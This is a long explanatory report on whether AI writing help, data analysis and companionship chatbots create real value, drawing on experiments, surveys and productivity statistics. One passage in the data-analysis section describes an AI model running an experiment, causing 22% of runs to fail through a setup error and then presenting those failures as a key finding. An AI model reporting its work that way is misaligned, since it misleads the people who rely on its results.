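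Better English doesn't necessarily get people more work. Over 80% of the jobseekers in the CV experiment came from countries where English isn't the native language, and van Inwegen and colleagues found that the tool improved their spelling more than it did for jobseekers from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Their chances of being hired rose by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with almost 0.4 for those from the English-speaking countries, though the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Without the tool, employers hired 2.6% of jobseekers from the non-English-speaking countries and 5.1% of those from the English-speaking ones, and the tool barely changed that gap.

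Language may not be the main obstacle to getting hired. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers on Freelancer.com treated a worker from South Asia as worth about $49 less than one from an English-speaking country, setting aside what they learned from the proposal. The estimate can't separate prejudice from beliefs about the quality of the work. Either way, employers can still see an applicant's country when the letter is better written.

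Scientists may benefit more, because journals and conferences judge long texts in English. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues used a detector to find preprints probably written with AI. Researchers posted more papers after they appeared to start using it, and the increase was especially large for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, which is consistent with English having held them back. But while more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI, it went with a worse chance in AI-assisted ones. Editors who had used complex prose as a rough guide to quality could no longer rely on it.

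### The cost to readers

When writing gets easier, people write more, and others have to read it. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while the average proposal grew from 89 words to 111. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and rankings that employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12. If those were of average length, employers went from reading about 1,100 words per job to about 1,900. Some of the growth in applications came from an influx of newcomers to the platform, which may have had causes other than ChatGPT.

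Academic conferences face the same problem on a larger scale. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before and 12,000 the year before that. Two other theory conferences grew by 50% and 66% in a year. STOC itself received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665 papers, even though no author could appear on more than five.

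This is only indirect evidence about writing help, because AI can now produce the results as well as the prose. The committee complains that people can submit progress on important problems without understanding it, though some of those papers may be valuable. ICLR notes that much of the growth in machine-learning papers came before AI tools were good enough to matter. But its organisers believe the tools have made things worse, because they can produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't check the claims.

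ICLR's 2026 data give some idea of how much time reviewers spend on weak papers. About 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of the reviewing committee. For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to 20 papers, and to one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors. The second limit will also keep out some good work, since the organisers say many papers in this group were excellent.

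Some authors seem not to have read their own submissions. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 that contain placeholders or statements that the results are invented. One says that "All values are simulated placeholder results" and should be replaced with real ones. The computer scientist Nihar Shah points out that this doesn't prove AI was involved. Twenty papers out of 60,000 is also a tiny share, though he checked by hand only some of what an automatic search had found.

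Readers can use AI too, but it isn't clear that this solves the problem. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, another machine-learning conference, which randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed limited help. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7% longer, so authors had slightly more to read. The groups differed less than planned because some reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, as 22.5% of those who answered a later survey admitted.

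STOC has responded by requiring a new signal that takes more effort to produce, a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This should reveal who understands their paper. But it also uses up some of the time that AI saved, since 1,665 talks of 25 minutes come to almost 700 hours, excluding preparation. It could also disadvantage the people who benefited most from writing help, because someone who can now write excellent English may still find it hard to speak it. STOC asks authors to put technical substance ahead of polish, which may help.

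In offices, the equivalent complaint is about "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort out what is missing or wrong. The term spread in September 2025 through a *Harvard Business Review* article about a survey by Stanford University researchers and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. A large minority of American office workers said they had received workslop in the past month and had spent considerable time dealing with it. The cost estimates deserve caution because recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and estimated the lost time from memory, and because BetterUp sells help with workplace problems and so has an interest in finding them. The survey also counted the harm from bad AI-assisted work but not the benefit of good AI-assisted work, which recipients may never have noticed.

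A chatbot could still plausibly save a writer time while wasting more of her readers' time. If a manager spends two minutes generating a five-page memo and ten colleagues each spend ten minutes looking for the point, the manager has saved perhaps an hour and the colleagues have lost an hour and 40 minutes. If she had asked the chatbot to cut her own draft to half a page, her colleagues would have benefited too.

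### Does AI make everyone's writing more alike?

Experiments suggest that people who accept suggestions from the same few chatbots end up writing more alike, at least when the AI supplies ideas or whole phrases. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them story ideas from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas better on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

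Each writer was therefore better off using the ideas, but readers as a group got less variety. Variety doesn't matter in safety notices, but it matters to a magazine editor choosing among 500 stories or a committee that wants ten independent opinions on a plan.

Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write argumentative essays with one of two language models or with none. Essays became more alike when people used a model that had been further trained on human feedback, but not when they used an older model without this training. The feedback-trained model tended to contribute more similar text, while the words people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as those of people writing without a model. Most chatbots have had some training of this kind, but current ones differ so much from the models in these experiments that the size of the effect may have changed.

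When AI makes people's writing more alike, it can also favour one culture's style. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked Indians and Americans to write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards American styles and away from local detail, and saved the Americans more effort. This complicates the case for helping people who write in a second language, because a chatbot can remove details that only they could have written.

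None of these experiments tested correction alone. Fixing a verb keeps the writer's ideas and most of the wording, so it should cause much less sameness than having a chatbot compose the text. Rewording probably falls in between, particularly if the writer accepts every suggestion.

### When does the help create value?

Whether help with writing benefits the reader depends largely on what the reader wants from the text. A tenant who asks a chatbot to make her letter about a leaking pipe clearer also helps her landlord, who needs to know which pipe it is and when he can come, and nobody else is worse off. The same is true of instructions, minutes and most messages between colleagues, provided that the writer has checked the text and it is no longer than it needs to be. Correcting a text nearly always helps the reader in this way, and composing one does when the writer supplies the facts and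 the chatbot only arranges them.

When applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, grants or conference places, one applicant's gain is mostly another's loss. Writing help still creates some value if it saves applicants time or lets employers see abilities that poor English had hidden, but it does harm when it hides differences that employers need to see. Both effects can occur in the same set of application letters. Evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that the harm is somewhat larger than the benefit, at least for short coding jobs.

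Employers and conference organisers can change that balance by asking for something else. For example, a bakery could drop the cover letter, ask applicants for three facts about their experience, and then pay the best few for a trial shift to see who can bake.

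## Does help with data analysis and office tasks lead to more or better work?

Chatbots save many office workers some time, but there is much less evidence that this leads to more or better work. Colleagues usually want the same thing from a report or a spreadsheet, so chatbots are less likely to harm an office than an employer choosing between job applications polished by chatbots. But one person's gain can still shrink at every step before it benefits anyone else.

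Suppose the charity worker would need four hours to compare two years of donations by hand, and a chatbot does it in two minutes. She spends an hour checking the list, so she saves nearly three hours. She spends one of them in a new meeting, goes home an hour early, and uses the rest to phone people who have stopped giving. Going home early is worth something to her, though only the phone calls can bring in money. But the calls add little to society if the people who agree to donate then give less to another charity.

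### What a chatbot does with a spreadsheet

A language model can easily make mistakes if it adds up a long column by predicting text, so when someone uploads a spreadsheet, current chatbots usually write a short program, run it and read the result. For the charity worker, the program would open both years' files, put names and dates into the same format, match the donors and list those missing from the second year. The chatbot might then draw a chart and explain the result.

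The program's arithmetic is nearly always right. Errors come from choices about what to count, such as which records belong to the same donor or whether "this year" means the calendar year or the charity's financial year. Suppose the program matches donors by email address and finds that 100 people have stopped giving, but 30 of them gave this year using a new address. No error message appears, so the charity sends those 30 people a letter asking why they stopped.

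A quick check would probably catch this. If the charity worker looks up ten of the 100 names at random, she has a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only three names were wrong, her chance would be 27%. Spot checks usually catch a bad rule, which spoils many rows, but they often miss rare slips. Missing a few slips may be fine in a fundraising letter but not in a payroll.

Mistakes of interpretation are harder to catch because every number can be correct. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the chart would have had no reason to doubt it.

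### Can current models do the whole job?

That experiment was part of a test by Epoch AI, the research group behind several of the polls on AI use. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff. They did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at deciding what to investigate or what a result means. Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

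Newer models have not changed that conclusion. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a chatbot to check its own analysis is a weak safeguard.

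This test is harsher than everyday use. The charity worker can look at a first attempt and ask for changes, and she needs a usable list more than a publishable report. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, the scores will understate how much of the original work models can do.

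Other tests of complete jobs also show low but rising scores. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, compares AI agents' work with that of paid freelancers. Its 240 projects, worth $600 each on average, are in fields from architecture to data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human judges rated the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. The agent that scored 16.1% was Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2.

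Untidy files make the work much harder. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects that would take people several weeks, built from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data exports. Fable 5 met every requirement on 3% of the 91 tasks. A report with one mistake fails this measure, but it might still save its reader days of work.

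### Does the time saved survive the checking?

A chatbot saves time on a task only if asking, waiting, checking and correcting take less time than doing the task without it:

**net time saved = time without the chatbot − (asking + waiting + checking + correcting)**

If checking a chatbot's work takes 20 minutes whatever the size of the job, using one can save hours on a four-hour comparison and waste time on a 15-minute one. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives some idea of how often AI saves or wastes time. In July 2026, the group asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten tasks. Of those who analyse data at work, 46% use AI for it. Across all ten tasks, workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of tasks where it did most or all of it. But about one AI-assisted task in six now takes longer than before, in some cases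 maybe because people do the task more thoroughly.

Workers used 66% of the AI's output unchanged or with only minor edits. That could mean the output was good or that workers didn't check it closely. Epoch AI found no consistent link between how much workers edited and whether they saved time.

For the 7.1% of workers who say AI now handles data analysis that they or their team once gave to a colleague or contractor, the alternative to AI was another person, possibly a skilled analyst. The analysis may now be faster and cheaper, but the person requesting it may be less able than the analyst to notice a bad rule for matching donors. The poll had no question about whether the results had got better or worse.

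People's estimates of the time they save can also be badly wrong. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), by the economist Alex Imas, reviews an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. AI made them 19% slower, but afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The misjudgement is more worrying, because polls still ask people to compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without AI.

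### What Microsoft measured instead of asking

The best evidence on ordinary office work comes from a randomised trial that recorded what people did on their computers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts an AI assistant into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. It can summarise a chain of emails, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a video meeting.

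The table shows weekly averages over the roughly six months of the trial. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Measure | Before the trial | Effect of getting Copilot | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Time in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
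| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Documents completed (regular Word users) | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |

Workers therefore dealt with about as many emails in less time. The 1.3-hour estimate is more reliable because it is based on a comparison of everyone who got Copilot with everyone who didn't. The 3.6-hour estimate is based on the assumption that all the time savings came from the roughly one in three workers who became regular users because they got a licence, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

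Some of the saving may also come from how the software measures email time. It counts a session as continuing until 15 minutes pass without the person opening another message, so someone who opens a message every ten minutes can appear to spend the whole hour on email. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which would reduce the measured time even if they read no faster, though fewer interruptions are also a benefit.

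Dillon and colleagues suggest that meetings may not have got shorter because people held more useful discussions in the same time, or because they couldn't change meetings on their own. The second explanation fits better, because workers can reorganise their own inboxes but need colleagues' agreement to cancel a weekly meeting, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), found as many firms where Copilot users' meeting time rose significantly as firms where it fell, which also suggests that the employer matters.

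Copilot made more difference to documents that several people worked on. Workers who used it regularly finished these about 25% sooner, saving around three days on documents that normally took 12. They didn't finish more documents overall, but the trial had too few regular Word users to measure small changes.

The researchers who ran the trial couldn't see the content of anyone's work, so they don't know whether emails or documents got better. Few participants used Copilot in Excel, so the trial also provides little evidence about data analysis. Microsoft sells Copilot and ran the study, but the flat results for meetings and documents do little to promote the product. Newer assistants can do far more than the one in the trial.

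### What do people do with the time?

Danish workers mostly spend the time they save with chatbots on more work. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and office clerks, in late 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 85% moved the time they saved to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. People could choose more than one answer.

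Some of the new work exists only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use. A survey of users' time savings would not count this work.

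Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who took up chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. By December 2024, average earnings and recorded hours had not measurably changed, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This was also true of daily users and of people who reported large time savings. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they estimated an average time saving of 3%, or just over an hour in a 37-hour Danish working week. If all of that had turned into higher pay, the later study should have detected it.

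The result doesn't rule out that chatbots made firms more productive. The researchers couldn't test this because they had firms' financial accounts only up to 2022. An accountant could become more productive without any change in her recorded pay or hours. She might serve more clients on the same salary while the firm keeps the extra income, or serve the same clients better without charging more.

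Danish chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They were too few to move the average, and chatbots may not have caused the changes, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations whose tasks suit language models, with little effect on unemployment. Unlike the Danish research, it relies on what AI could do in an occupation rather than on who actually used it.

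In the United States, chatbots both replace tasks and add new ones. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) covers employed people who use AI at least as much for work as for personal matters. In March 2026, 27% of them said that AI had replaced some of their tasks, and 21% said that they had started doing new ones because of it. A new task might be data analysis by someone who can't write code. Such a task may be the most valuable thing the chatbot does, even if it takes up time instead of saving it.

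### When the next step can't keep up

Scientific research is a good example of what happens when people speed up only part of a job. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues report that 637 American and British scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

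A bigger backlog can still be useful, because a scientist with 20 good ideas and time to test five may choose better ones than a scientist who has only five. But the benefit depends on how well she chooses, and it will be much smaller than the growth in ideas. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, took part in the study with MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves.

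Anthropic's own staff have a similar problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Yet even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in the company's Claude sessions, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

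Anthropic is an extreme case. Its sales per person may have risen partly because more companies wanted its product, and fast growth could explain some of the extra meetings. Still, the figures show why adding up an agent's hours is a poor way to measure output.

Employers can remove some of these bottlenecks. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. They are Anthropic's customers, so they are likely to be more enthusiastic than most. But their account fits the Copilot trial, in which a person's employer predicted their use of the tool better than their industry or earlier work habits did.

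### Do firms produce more?

The clearest gains are in jobs where output is easy to count. Imas cites a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a software firm, who resolved 14 to 15% more problems per hour with an AI assistant. The least experienced improved by 30 to 35%, while the most skilled gained little and sometimes gave slightly worse answers. Each solved problem also helps a customer almost immediately.

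General business advice has a weaker record. In a five-month trial from 2023 that Imas also reviews, 640 small business owners in Kenya received either a GPT-4 assistant or an ordinary business guide. The assistant had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling ones did 8 to 10% worse. Current models might give better advice, but owners would still have to choose which advice to follow. The trial is valuable because it measured business results, not just how quickly people finished tasks.

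The evidence across whole industries comes mostly from surveys of executives. More than 80% of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. In another survey, almost 750 American finance chiefs perceived gains well above the roughly 0.4 to 0.8% implied by their firms' revenue in 2025. The researchers think revenue may take time to catch up. The finance chiefs may also have overestimated the gains, like the programmers who felt faster than they were.

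### From a task to the whole economy

Economists often estimate the effect on the whole economy with a simple rule based on a theorem by Charles Hulten:

**economy-wide gain ≈ share of work affected × average cost saving on that work**

Suppose data analysis makes up 5% of all work, people use chatbots for 40% of it, and the chatbots cut the cost of that portion by 30% after checking. The productivity gain is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.6%. This is a one-time gain, so spread over ten years it would add about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

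If a third of attempts fail and save nothing, the gain drops to 0.4%. If each failure also wastes 30% of the task's normal cost, the average saving is 10% and the gain drops to 0.2%.

The rule works best for small savings on work that people already do. It assumes that they put the freed time to equally good use, which the evidence on bottlenecks makes doubtful. It also leaves out analysis that nobody would otherwise have done, because there is no earlier cost to cut. If the charity worker would otherwise have guessed, the rule would assign no value to her comparison, even if it helped the charity keep hundreds of donors.

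In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the rule to forecast a low gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years. He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of work in that time and cut the total cost of that work by about 14%. Humlum and Vestergaard cite the annual figure, less than 0.07 percentage points, alongside a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on experiments with early chatbots. His forecast is now mainly of historical interest, because models can do much more and nearly half of the Americans who analyse data at work already use AI for it.

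Anthropic's estimate is much higher. Claude judged that AI cuts the time for a typical task by about 80%, and from this the company calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted it over ten years. In January 2026, the company adjusted for tasks that Claude judged it had failed, which lowered the estimate to about 1.2 points for the kinds of task people do on its consumer website and about 1.0 for those that businesses send through their own software. The 1.2 figure is close to 1.8 multiplied by the 67% success rate in Anthropic's conversations.

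Even the lower estimates are probably too high for the models they describe. The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the work after a conversation ends, and it counts a failure as saving no time, although an unnoticed one can do a lot of harm. On the other hand, it assumes that AI won't improve beyond its late-2025 level. Acemoglu's forecast concerns output from labour and capital together, while Anthropic's concerns output per hour of work, but that difference is far too small to explain why one forecast is at least 14 times the other.

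Workers' own reports suggest a modest effect so far. In 2024, Americans who used generative AI at work said it saved them 5 to 6% of their hours. Averaged over all workers, the saving is about 1.4% of hours, or just under seven minutes per worker a day, according to the studies that Imas reviews. How much of the saved time becomes extra output is unknown.

### Do the official figures show it?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, but above the average of about 1.4% a year that Brynjolfsson gives for the decade before 2025. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is the combined effect of everything that has changed since then, including AI.

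Brynjolfsson thinks AI explains a good part of the improvement. In February 2026, he argued in the Financial Times that a productivity take-off had become visible, with growth of about 2.7% in 2025. The government had just revised its count of jobs down by about 403,000 while output stayed strong, so each worker must have produced more than the earlier figures implied. He describes a "J-curve", in which firms first spend time on training and reorganisation, which statistics don't count as output, and see the benefits later. But he also said that most businesses still used AI for narrow tasks such as translation and summaries, while a small group of heavy users had agents complete entire processes. Even if he is right about AI, everyday office help may not be the main cause.

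Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is more cautious. He had doubted that AI was affecting the national figures, but Imas reports that he accepted Brynjolfsson's view in March 2026, when revised data showed growth of 2.8% over a year. By November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. This construction counts as output whether or not anyone uses the finished buildings for something valuable, so strong GDP growth is weak evidence that the spreadsheets chatbots produce are valuable.

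Furman's reading fits the latest figures better, although one year of productivity data is weak evidence for either view. Growth can slow because firms hire ahead of demand, and later revisions often change the estimate. If everyday chatbot use were adding 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, a large benefit in money terms, nobody could detect it in the national statistics.

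### Where the chain breaks

The evidence is weakest on whether saving people time helps their organisation achieve more. Researchers have timed emails and looked up salaries, but they have rarely checked whether clients got better advice or a charity raised more money. Some of the benefit is also lost wherever the next step in the process can't go any faster, as the scientists' backlogs and the flood of agents' output at Anthropic suggest.

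An organisation can test for itself whether a chatbot's analysis improves its results. The charity could write to a random half of the people on the chatbot's list and compare their donations with those of the other half. If the letters brought in $3,000 more than they cost, that figure would be a better measure of the analysis's value than the hours saved. The comparison would not show whether donors would otherwise have given the money to other charities.

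Help with data analysis is probably most valuable to organisations that have useful records but nobody who can analyse them. A large firm with its own analysts mainly gets the same answers sooner. A small charity may get an answer for the first time, but it is also less likely to have someone who would notice errors in the analysis.

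## Does chatbot companionship help or harm people?

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while, and programs built for therapy have eased depression over several weeks. But longer experiments have not shown that people who turn to a chatbot for company become less lonely overall. In a 2026 experiment, regular ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks. Only a tiny share of users show signs of a crisis, but for ChatGPT that can be more than a million people.

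### Four uses that people call companionship

*Casual chat* is conversation for its own sake, such as the widower's evening talk about the news. *Emotional support* means confiding in a chatbot about a problem, such as a row with a sister. In *role-play*, the program acts as a friend, a partner or a fictional character, mostly on companion apps like Character.ai and Replika. *Treatment* means using a program designed to relieve a condition such as depression.

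Evidence about one of these uses is weak evidence about the others. A therapy program has a goal, a method and, in a trial, usually staff watching for emergencies, while the widower's chatbot has none of these. A problem among Character.ai's keenest users may not affect someone who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to his sister. The evidence also differs in quality. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that therapy chatbots have had more randomised trials, while research on companion chatbots is more often observational or based on interviews.

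Companionship can look much more common than it is when surveys count it together with social interaction and emotional support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support" in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly. Most of those who had used AI in these ways had used a general-purpose chatbot.

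### Relief that lasts an evening

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after either kind of conversation. It didn't clearly change after YouTube, and it rose by 5 points after doing nothing. The chatbot group had only 54 people. The chatbot ran on a pre-GPT-4 model, so even a fairly primitive one seems able to provide some relief.

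A longer experiment compared 314 people who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week with 362 who only reported how lonely they felt. On average, loneliness fell by about 6 points during a session, or 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores normally vary). But loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the group without a chatbot, and the gap between the groups didn't grow. The chatbot seems to have made people feel less lonely by a similar amount on most days, without a benefit that built up over the week.

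How much loneliness fell depended on how the chatbot behaved. In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for a businesslike assistant built on the same model. De Freitas and colleagues think this was mainly because the companion made people feel heard.

Brief relief can still be valuable. People value a pleasant evening without expecting it to cure loneliness, and a widower may be glad of an easier hour before bed.

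### What happens over several weeks?

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the university. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student every day, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence diary entry. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the diary did, but it was no better than the diary at reducing loneliness.

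Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler possible explanation is that new students get more from texting someone they could see again in person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

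Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that some people got a warm chatbot that tried to build a relationship and others a cold, formal one. The warm chatbot gave people a bigger mood boost right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups were about equally lonely, depressed and anxious. The margins of error rule out a benefit from warmth of more than about 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.10 for social health.

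Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations), the opposite of what supporters of chatbots for emotional support would hope. The trial shows that a warm chatbot was no better than a cold one over a month, but it can't show whether either was better than no chatbot, because every participant used one.

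### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier than light users, but this could happen even if chatbots reduced loneliness. Suppose 100 lonely people score 3 on a loneliness scale and 100 others score 2. Sixty of the lonely people and 20 of the others use a chatbot heavily, which lowers each heavy user's score by 0.2. The heavy users would still average 2.55, compared with 2.33 for everyone else, even though the chatbot made each of them less lonely.

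In the best-known trial on this question, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. At the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

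The random assignment doesn't tell us whether the extra time caused these problems, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which deals with the problem in the example above, but that adjustment doesn't account for what happened during the month. Someone whose partner left in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also end the month lonelier.

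Random assignment can show the effect of the voice or topic that people were given. For example, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely. But the researchers compared people who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, and the assignment itself affected that time. People talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so comparing two people who each talked for four minutes may match an unusually light user of voice with a typical user of text. That makes the reported advantage of voice over text less certain. Average loneliness fell during the month, but without a group that had no chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was the reason.

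In a companion study, OpenAI and MIT researchers used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare and concentrated among a small group of heavy users. An average across all users could therefore hide a large effect, good or bad, on that group.

Following people for longer helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss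 of connection. Both directions are plausible, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.ai, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the study measured all three at the second survey, so it's unclear which came first. Someone who moved to a new city might lose touch with friends and then turn to Character.ai. The estimated effects were also very small, and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't take part again.

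### What happens when people stop?

Experiments that take chatbots away avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who stops using them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services, and the researchers checked for new ChatGPT conversations on any device.

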